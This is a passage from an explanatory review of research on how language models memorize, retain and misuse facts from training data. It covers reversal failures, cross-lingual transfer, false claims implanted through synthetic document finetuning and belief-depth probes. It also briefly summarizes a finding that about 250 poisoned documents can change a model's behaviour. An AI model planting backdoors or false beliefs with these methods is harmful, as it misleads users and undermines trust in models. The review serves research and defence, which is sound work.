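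*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method but had very small transformers memorize random labels. It found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter, much lower than the other two figures. In all three studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of bits per parameter depends on what the model has to store and how the researchers count it.

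The number of exposures also affects how much a model memorizes from random strings. Morris and colleagues used the same number of training steps in every run, so each sequence was repeated fewer times when the dataset was larger. With 8 million sequences, each appeared about 256 times, and the model they examined in detail stored only a little more than half as much as it did with smaller datasets. They expect that it would have stored as much if trained for longer.

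Their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also implies that a model can keep very little of an ordinary training corpus word for word. A model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have room for about 0.002 bits per token. When they trained models on real web text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models kept less about each passage and got better at predicting text they hadn't seen.

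### What one exposure adds and how fast it fades

Capacity measurements describe a model at the end of training. To see what happens after each exposure to a fact, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training data of OLMo, an open model (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*). OLMo's developers have published its training data and saved copies of the model from partway through training, so the researchers could resume training from a saved copy and change only a small part of the data.

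GPT-4 wrote the passages, which describe fictional things such as the fortieth government of Mars. Chang and colleagues trained the model on some passages ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. They trained it on others ten times with a new paraphrase each time, and on a third group only once. After every step, they recorded the probability that the model gave to a missing phrase in three kinds of test sentence: sentences from the passage, paraphrases of them, and sentences that combined information from several sentences.

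The probability of the right phrase jumped after each exposure, peaked within 50 steps and then began to fall. It hadn't fallen all the way back when the next exposure came, so the gains accumulated. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined information. After the final exposure, the gain faded quickly at first and then more slowly. Each tenfold increase in steps since the peak removed about the same share of the gain.

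Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences, but the gains also tended to fade faster. About 2,000 steps into the run, both groups had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. But the difference in fading was small and inconsistent. In a copy of the model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, gains on reworded sentences faded at the same rate in both groups, and gains on sentences that combined information faded slightly faster after paraphrases.

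Varied text made a far bigger difference in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments than in Chang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that OLMo had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in which many people and places appear in many wordings. It may have learned to connect facts to names, as the model with celebrities did, and so had less to gain from paraphrases of a new passage. Another possible reason is that Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, which can rise without changing the model's answer.

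The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. But a model gained no more from each exposure later in training than it had earlier. Chang and colleagues infer that more training data helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them, rather than because it makes the model learn faster.

If gains fade between exposures, the spacing of the exposures matters as well as their number. Chang and colleagues propose a *learnability threshold*, the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. Beyond it, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. When they reduced the number of sequences in each training step from 2,048 to 128, the model gained more from each exposure but forgot faster, and the estimated threshold, measured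 in tokens of text, became dozens of times shorter.

This claim is stronger than their experiment can establish. They estimated the threshold by extending the fading curve to zero, and in the repeated conditions they only tested exposures 100 steps apart. A direct test would space exposures more widely than the threshold and check that nothing accumulates. They also note that the threshold probably varies with the number of related facts in the data. Still, steady fading helps explain how a model can be trained on a fact many times and not retain it.

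### The plateau before recall

A model trained from scratch may gain nothing from its first exposures to a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies modelled on Allen-Zhu and Li's. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences in every new biography. For each person, they used 20 templates in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model that had only memorized sentences would fail the test.

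Training went through three phases. The model first learned, very quickly, which values were common, such as which cities people in the dataset tended to come from. Its performance then hardly changed for a long time, staying at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals. Finally, it began to recall facts about particular people.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Each person appeared less often as the population grew, so the plateau must have ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person at every population size. Until then, the models recalled almost none of a person's attributes, even after repeated exposure to her.

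Zucchet and colleagues traced the delay to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much information each position takes from other positions. To recall a birthplace, the model has to pass information from the person's name to the position where the birthplace comes next. Early in training, attention from that position to the name was weak, so a wrong prediction did little to change the parameters that process the name. This attention increased during the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The first model had apparently spent the plateau learning how to look facts up, which it had to do before it could learn the facts.

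This may be why Chang and colleagues saw gains from the first exposure, since OLMo had learned to look up facts long before it was trained on text about the government of Mars. The earlier stage may also show in their results, where the 1-billion-parameter model behaved much more erratically in its earliest saved copy than in later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some training before it can acquire facts reliably.

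Real people aren't all mentioned equally often, so Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared. They made a person's frequency proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is the person's rank and α controls how unequal the frequencies are (at α = 0, everyone is equally common). The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, with 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. Frequent repetition of a few people seems to help the model learn to look up facts, which it can then do for everyone else. When the frequencies were too unequal, the plateau lengthened again, probably because the model overfit to the most common people.

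After the plateau, unequal frequencies slowed learning because the rarest people took longest to learn. The best value of α therefore depended on how much of the training the plateau took up, and was higher for larger populations and shorter runs. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed mixture. This offers a partial explanation for Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity effect. It also means that showing a model a person less often can sometimes improve its recall of her, if the freed-up text is used to repeat other people early enough.

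As soon as the model began to recall facts about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the data. It was less confident about these people than about those it had seen, but still much more confident than it should have been. Learning to retrieve an employer from a name apparently led it to produce an employer for any name.

When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned their model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns stayed stable, so finetuning had probably overwritten stored facts rather than damaged the model's ability to look them up. They note that forgetting was more severe than in Chang and colleagues' experiment, probably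 because the new training data differed more from the old. A model can therefore lose a fact it has seen many times if the exposures stop and the training data changes.

### From invented people to real text

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to commercial models. Chang and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters, but most of the other studies used far smaller ones. There is some reason to extrapolate the capacity figure, because Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter in models whose sizes differed by a factor of 500. There is no similar evidence that facts generally need 1,000 exposures. The same study found that some design details made no difference at 1,000 exposures but did at 100, where the Llama and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2's.

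The text is also unusually easy to learn from. A template states one fact per sentence, and in Zucchet and colleagues' biographies the full name always comes before the attribute. A newspaper article may spread the same information over several paragraphs or mention it only in passing. *FictionalQA* (2025) criticises template-based biographies as artificial and formulaic, and provides invented facts in documents that imitate several kinds of web page. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their main tests with biographies written by Llama and got similar results, but Llama wrote each one from a list of the same six attributes, so they still resemble one another more than real biographies do.

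Experiments that test verbatim memorization can use real text and still control how often it repeats. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes a training corpus of about 84 billion tokens, most of it educational web text, with 2 percent from Project Gutenberg's collection of old books. The corpus includes groups of 500 book passages, and the passages in each group appear a set number of times, from 1 to 128, so a single training run covers every level of repetition. These counts are less certain than they would be with invented text, because a web page may quote one of the books.

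The least realistic feature of the biographies may be that their facts are unrelated. Allen-Zhu and Li drew attributes independently, so a person's major doesn't help predict her employer, and most of their experiments gave everyone the same number of exposures. Real attributes are correlated, so a model that learns the patterns needs fewer bits for each new fact. But relying on those patterns can also lead the model to a wrong answer about a person who doesn't fit them, an error that can't arise when every attribute is random.

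## Training experiments in which repeated text teaches only part, or the wrong thing

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and order of their biographies, their models could answer questions about facts they could previously only recite. Other failures are harder to fix by adding text. A model that completes a sentence correctly may be unable to answer a question that gives the end of the sentence and asks for the beginning, however often the sentence appears in training. A fact it learned in Arabic may be missing from its answers in English. Training on documents that clearly warn that a claim is false can also lead a model to assert the claim.

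### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a training corpus repeats that Maren Oskvig designed the harbour bridge, always with her name before the bridge. A person who read this could say who designed the bridge. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same.

They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. For a third group, the text gave both orders in separate documents, so that the models had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Berglund and colleagues then finetuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and questioned them in new wordings. The largest, with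 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent partly reflects the grading, because the model had to reproduce a description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something if training raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after her description without making it the most likely answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, and found no detectable difference at any model size. As far as output probabilities can show, the models hadn't encoded the fact from description to name at all.

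Changing the training settings did not help the models reverse the statements they were trained on, nor did using a model from another family (Llama-1), enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, or rewriting the facts as questions and answers. The models do understand that such statements can be reversed, because GPT-4 reverses them easily when the original statement is in its prompt.

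Real facts show a similar asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. This produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33 percent of the pairs. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the invented celebrities provide, because outsiders don't know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's later training may also have made it less likely to give information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

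The likely cause is the direction of next-token training, since a sentence that begins with Oskvig's name never requires the model to predict her from the bridge. Berglund and colleagues suggest, only as a tentative sketch, that the update adds information about the bridge to the model's representation of Oskvig but adds nothing about her to its representation of the bridge. This fits research they cite, which estimated how much each training example influences an output and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the reverse order. They also note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, so finetuning alone doesn't explain it.

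If the direction of training causes the reversal curse, a model that has to predict earlier words from later ones should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model whose training includes filling in missing stretches of text. GLM got about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama got 0. The two models differ in other ways, so it is stronger evidence that a new finetuning method called BICO raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

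Another remedy is to change the text rather than the training method. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order. They kept names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Maren Oskvig" would not become "Oskvig Maren". These models did far better on reversed questions than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

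Without such remedies, a developer depends on the corpus to state each fact in both orders. Large corpora do this for famous facts, but Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and some will appear in only one order.

By 2026, the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 on the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests. This doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in their training data, since other web pages may state many of these facts the other way round. The models' success on reversed multiple-choice questions doesn't show it either. Those questions may not require reverse recall, because the model can start from each name on the list and check whether the description fits.

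Anyone counting exposures therefore has to count sentences that put the name first separately from those that put the description first. If all 60 sentences about the bridge start with Oskvig's name, the count for "Who designed the harbour bridge?" may be close to zero.

### Facts learned in one language

An English word and its Arabic equivalent enter a model as different tokens, but the same layers process both, so a bilingual model could in principle store a fact once and use it in either language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens by training models from scratch on text containing invented facts.

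They had language models write 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents in each of English, Arabic and Russian, including news items, advertisements and forum replies, that stated or implied the fact in about 20 tokens. The invented names changed script with the language, so a model couldn't match facts across languages by spelling. They tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions with four options each.

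In models with 360 million parameters, trained on one language at a time, accuracy in English rose from 34 percent with no exposures to 96 percent. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so some wrong options must have been easy to rule out even with no exposures. Gaber and colleagues point out that this curve agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that 1,000 exposures are enough for nearly perfect storage, and extends it to facts scattered through ordinary web text. But their questions test recognition, and a model might need more exposures to produce "celery stalks" without seeing it on a list.

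They then trained bilingual models and divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group had a different combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each language. To separate the effects of the two languages, they fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in English = a + b × (English exposures) + c × (Arabic exposures)

The ratio c/b measures how much an Arabic exposure helps the model answer in English, where 100 percent would mean that an Arabic document helps as much as an English one. Gaber and colleagues calculated the same ratio for questions in Arabic and averaged the two.

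For English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language raised accuracy on average only 0.9 percent as much as an exposure in the same language. In the line fitted to the English questions, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy by 49 percentage points, and 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9 percent for English and Arabic. Neither mixing Arabic and English words within training documents nor adding a training objective that rewarded similar internal states for matching passages helped much.

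English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else, so Gaber and colleagues repeated the test with two copies of English. They doubled the model's vocabulary by giving every token a twin with a different number, then used the original tokens for half the text and the twins for the other half. Both copies had the same grammar and words, yet the transfer score was indistinguishable from zero, even with 7 billion parameters and even when the model trained on the same documents in both copies. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent facts learned in one copy from transferring to the other.

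Gaber and colleagues then made each pair of twins share part of their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The score was 8.6 percent when the twins shared a fifth of the vector and 82.7 percent when they shared half. When the twins started with identical embeddings that could diverge during training, the score was 78.6 percent.

This suggested a remedy for real languages. They used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English equivalent, kept the Arabic word order and grammar, and trained on the result. The score rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. Doing the same with Russian raised the score from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. With a shuffled dictionary, which matched the same English words to the wrong Arabic words, the Arabic score was only 3 percent. Writing Arabic words in Latin letters didn't help at all. A shared token apparently has to mean the same thing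 in both languages before facts will carry over.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Each result comes from a single training run, and the margin of error around the 0.9 percent runs from −5.5 to 7.4. The choice of formula matters even more. A curve fits the data better than a straight line because accuracy levels off with more exposures. With a curve, the Arabic score is 0.15 percent before the dictionary treatment and 0.49 percent after it. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its estimate of transfer hard to interpret. Both formulas show almost no transfer in ordinary bilingual training, but they give different estimates of how much the dictionary helps.

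Earlier research found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow. Gaber and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the use of raw accuracy as a measure. A larger model learns more from every exposure, so its accuracy can rise in both languages even if the relative value of a foreign-language document does not. Their objection is reasonable, but their largest model is small by commercial standards and learned only two languages. English and French also share many tokens, so more knowledge may carry over between them than between English and Arabic.

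### Warnings that training ignores

A false claim can also appear often in the training text, even when its writer says it is false. *Negation Neglect* (2026) describes what happens when a model trains on a false claim surrounded by warnings.

The experiments use *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a finished model further on machine-written documents that mention a chosen claim, to see whether the model adopts it. The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warning that the claim was false and that nobody should believe it.

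They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim and asked it 50 questions per claim, including some designed to catch a model that was only repeating the documents. Before finetuning, an average of 2.5 percent of answers treated the claim as true. This rose to 92.4 percent after finetuning on documents without warnings, and to 88.6 percent after finetuning on documents with them. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

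The model could understand the warnings. When the same documents were in its prompt instead of its training data, only 15.3 percent of its answers treated the claims as true. Other models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, also treated the claims as true after training, despite the warnings. So did a smaller Qwen model when the documents labelled the claims as fiction or gave them a low probability.

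More specific denials worked better. When the documents also described what really happened, such as the American sprinter Noah Lyles winning the race, belief fell to 39.9 percent. When they put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for another, which was about an invented man who was "not a dentist". The finetuned model denied in open-ended answers that he was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when completing a sentence about his job, because training had taught the association between the man and the word along with the denial.

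Next-token training partly explains this. A warning at the top of a page doesn't change the words of the later sentence "Sheeran won the gold medal", so to predict that sentence the model still has to raise the probability of "gold medal" after Sheeran's name. Putting "did not win" in the sentence changes the words the model has to predict, so training pushes it toward the denial.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a model can learn to predict the documents just as well without accepting the claim. The researchers showed this by adding 150 questions to the training data, with answers that denied the claim or left it out. The resulting model predicted documents with repeated warnings as accurately as one trained without these questions, yet it denied the claim in conversation. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned.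 They conclude that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't explain why.

An informal test by someone else is weak evidence against the finding that labelling a claim as fiction doesn't protect a model from it. In the test, attributing the false story to a known author of fiction reduced the model's belief much more than plainly stating that the document was false. But the test covered only one claim, and the person who ran it later put most of the effect down to differences in phrasing, which may have taught the model to reject that particular claim.

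These results don't imply that a model trained on the Harry Potter novels will think that wizards exist. Many sentences in ordinary web text describe Harry Potter as a character in a book, and these work like the denials that models did learn. In an unpublished run, the researchers trained on equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and that denied it within the sentence. For the least believable claims, the denials had more effect than the assertions.

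A count of co-occurrences gives the same total for 1,000 pages that report Sheeran's victory, 1,000 that report it with a warning, and 1,000 that deny it outright. But a model trained on either set of reports would probably accept the claim, while one trained on the denials would probably reject it.

### How deeply a model takes up an implanted claim

A model might repeat that Sheeran won a medal without using the claim for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted claim resembles the facts a model learned in its original training. They test whether the model applies the claim to related problems, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the claim as they represent true statements.

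They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and grouped them by plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. A second group misstated recent events that the training data covered. A third group were technical errors, such as a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself. The least plausible claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

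For synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues first wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then had a language model generate about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, of around 500 tokens each. They finetuned the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

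They compared this with prompting, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts that Claude had written, and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parameters associated with a particular fact.

#### Using the claim and defending it

One of the false claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether a model would apply it, Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models with the prompt and models finetuned on documents mostly answered in line with the false claim, except when the claim was among the least plausible. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. Direct editing links a short subject to a short object, so it is a poor fit for a claim with many connected details.

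Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false claim, either in a prompt or by finetuning on synthetic documents. They told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model debate the model for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while finetuned models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the synthetic documents.

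No method of extending a model's reasoning consistently reduced its belief in the claims either. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model recalled that the usual advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

The result could depend on the question, though. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single test of belief would have shown only one of these responses.

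#### Looking for the claim in hidden states

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using general knowledge they hadn't altered. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. Most claims passed, apart from the least plausible, whether they were implanted by finetuning or prompting. Since prompted models readily abandoned their claims under pressure, passing this test is not good evidence of a deep belief.

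They therefore tried a stricter test. They finetuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not finetuned it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This probe could learn any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and everything else. Because half of the implanted claims were true, it couldn't succeed just by recognising that a statement came from synthetic documents.

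The stricter probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all the claims about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the claims it missed, no simple difference in the hidden states separated the implanted falsehood from real knowledge.

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have accepted the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied on features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a statement was. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have been detecting this difference in style.

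#### What repetition and variety add

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more text than Gaber and colleagues' models needed, since 1,000 of their 20-token documents total only 20,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different models, and in one experiment they were trained from scratch. But most of Slocum and colleagues' claims had to replace something the model had already learned, unlike claims about an invented spice.

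For the more plausible claims, a few thousand documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones. Variety mattered more for the least plausible claims. Belief in one of them fell from 80 to 50 percent when Slocum and colleagues used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same amount of training.

When all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the claim as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it applied the claim much less often to related problems. How often a text states a claim may therefore predict direct answers but be a poor predictor of wider use. Models took up a claim almost equally well whether the documents attributed it to real institutions, invented ones or none.

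The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. On most tests, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in success between claims. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted success less well.

How plausible a claim sounds to a person does not reliably predict whether a model will learn it. The claims in *Negation Neglect* include an Olympic victory by Ed Sheeran, which sounds absurd, yet models took up the claims at an average rate above 90 percent when there were no warnings. Differences in models, documents and questions may explain some of the contrast with the false law of gravity. Another possible reason is that a false race result conflicts with only a few facts about one event, while a different law of gravity conflicts with planetary orbits, tides and every physics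 textbook in the original training data.

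## Learning from one exposure, a few, or none

The models in the last section trained on facts hundreds or thousands of times and still couldn't use them in reverse or in another language. But a model can also know something about what it has rarely seen. After one exposure to a sentence, a model's probabilities can often distinguish it from a close paraphrase, and a model can judge some kinds of phrase correctly when its training data contained no examples of them.

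### Recognising a sentence after one exposure

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, adapted a classic human memory experiment. Orhan further trained 19 open models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts that were unlikely to be in their earlier training data. Each model trained on every sentence one, two or three times.

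Orhan's recognition test paired each studied sentence with a new one and compared the model's loss on the two. A lower loss on the studied sentence counted as recognition, so guessing would be right half the time. After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very high, and after two or three they were nearly perfect. They also did well when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one, or differed from it only by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation".

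The one-word test is weaker evidence than the main result, because a model may prefer a writer's own word to a substitute before it has trained on either sentence. This preference can't explain the main result, for which Orhan drew both sentences at random from the same blogs, or the models' ability to tell studied strings of 25 random words from new ones. After one exposure to such strings, models even gave them a lower loss than ordinary English sentences. Part of that reversal was a general shift towards gibberish, since the training also raised the loss on ordinary sentences.

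Every model exceeded the accuracy that the psychologist Roger Shepard measured for people in a similar experiment in 1967. But Shepard's volunteers had to say which sentence they had seen, while Orhan measured losses without prompting the models for an answer. The result shows that one exposure changed the models' probabilities, but not that a model could report having seen the sentence or answer a question about its content.

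Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave each model the first half of a sentence and let it continue with the most probable words. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models, mostly the larger ones, did very well on ordinary sentences, and after three, most models were nearly perfect. Only the best models could recall random words, and they needed three exposures. Orhan examined one model more closely. The sentences it recalled perfectly after one exposure were shorter than the others but had been no more predictable beforehand.

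Orhan then trained GPT-J on news articles to see how long its memory of the blog sentences would last. Recall fell steeply over the first ten or so updates and slowly after that, and it was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Recognition declined much less. After about ten updates, GPT-J could no longer recall the random words, but it could still distinguish the strings it had studied from new ones. A model that fails a recall test may therefore still retain a detectable trace of the text.

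These results come from favourable conditions. For each experiment, Orhan searched for the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) and the batch size (the number of examples in each update) that gave the best memory. Developers choose these settings for other reasons and usually train on much larger batches.

### Passages that seem forgotten and then return

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied single exposures under ordinary training conditions in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They used two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers have published the training data in order, along with copies of each model from many points in training. They selected passages that appeared once, early in each model's training, and kept only those that a compression program shrank by less than a fifth, because models easily learn repetitive text. To guard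 against hidden repeats, they also reran the analysis without any passage that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text.

Duan and colleagues gave each saved copy of the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens. The models never came close to reproducing most of the passages. For the others, the number of edits rose and fell from one copy to the next, with no overall trend. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at one point and fewer than 10 within the next 10,000 training steps, although they hadn't appeared in the training data again. Duan and colleagues call these *latent memories*.

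If the parameters still hold such a passage, changing them slightly might make the model reproduce it. To test this, the researchers added a little random noise to every parameter of the earlier copy, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation of each passage. This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages that the model had never reproduced or had yet to train on. Drawing 200 random continuations from the unaltered model didn't work at any of four levels of randomness. However, the unaltered model gave the latent passages a much lower loss than the others, so a comparison of losses like Orhan's might have identified them.

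Duan and colleagues' latent memories showed no trend, whereas the gains from new passages in Chang and colleagues' experiment faded steadily. The results may differ because Chang and colleagues averaged over all their passages, while the latent memories are a small group selected because they reappeared.

### Predictable text and copies that nobody counted

A passage that a model reproduces after one apparent exposure may not be a memory of that exposure. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that memorizing a passage word for word from a single exposure is probably an illusion. In their sample from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, 94 percent of the passages that the model could continue for 32 tokens occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read through the other 6 percent and sorted them into four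 groups:

| Share of the low-count passages | What they contained |
|---|---|
| 54% | Standard templates, usually with the variable part already in the prompt |
| 21% | Variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| 17% | Patterns that continue predictably, such as numbers in order |
| 8% | Combinations of common patterns, with the rule for combining them in the prompt |

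Some of these passages had near-copies in the training data that an exact text search missed. The model could produce the others without having seen them. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by testing copies of the model saved before it trained on those passages.

They also tested single exposures directly by inserting a new web passage into one batch for partly trained Pythia models and continuing training for 200 steps. With 128 examples in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model at its best reproduced an average of 12 tokens in a row, or about 5 when they shuffled the passage's tokens. Larger batches gave shorter matches for the unshuffled passages, probably because each update averages over the whole batch. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. They conclude that a model smaller than this one is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.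 The test may even have overstated memorization, because they restarted the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, which gives the first few batches extra influence.

This is compatible with Orhan's recognition results, because a passage can become slightly more probable without becoming the most probable continuation for 32 tokens in a row. The difference in recall probably comes from Orhan's shorter sentences and from settings chosen to maximise memorisation.

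Duan and colleagues' latent memories are harder to reconcile with the argument. Two of their printed examples are an automatic reply from an Ubuntu support channel, which directs Spanish speakers elsewhere, and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Text like this usually exists in many slightly different versions, and a filter for 30 identical tokens would miss a version with a few words changed. In their favour, if near-copies were enough, adding noise might also have brought out passages that the model had yet to train on, and it didn't. But they chose the latent passages because a later copy of the model reproduced them, and they didn't choose the unseen passages this way, so the two groups may also differ in how predictable they are. A better test would insert unpredictable new passages once and follow them through the rest of training.

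Larger models might also need fewer exposures. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. Models also memorized more when the passages appeared later in training. Even a model that has memorized a passage doesn't have to store every word of it. A copy of the smaller model that had never trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copy had apparently memorized.

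A small number of documents can have a large effect when they all teach the same thing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest, so the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. Gu and colleagues found that the share mattered a great deal for biographies, but their models had to store more than a million separate facts, which takes far more capacity than one behaviour.

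### A construction removed from the training data

Models can also learn a construction from text that is merely similar to it. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", though "five beautiful days" is far more common. The phrase is odd because "a" normally comes before a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed such phrases from a training corpus and trained new models on the rest to test whether a model has to see them to accept them.

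The corpus has about 100 million words, chosen to match the amount of language a person might encounter. Misra and Mahowald found the construction in 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02 percent. They tested their models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as acceptable and didn't occur in the corpus. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four damaged versions. One had the adjective and number in the wrong order, and the other three each lacked the article, the adjective or the number. The score was the phrase's probability in context, adjusted for its length and how common its words were.

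Models trained on the full corpus passed 70 percent of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Chance would be 20 percent if all five versions were equally likely to score highest. 47 percent is well above both figures. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous word or the previous three passed none of the items, even when trained on the full corpus.

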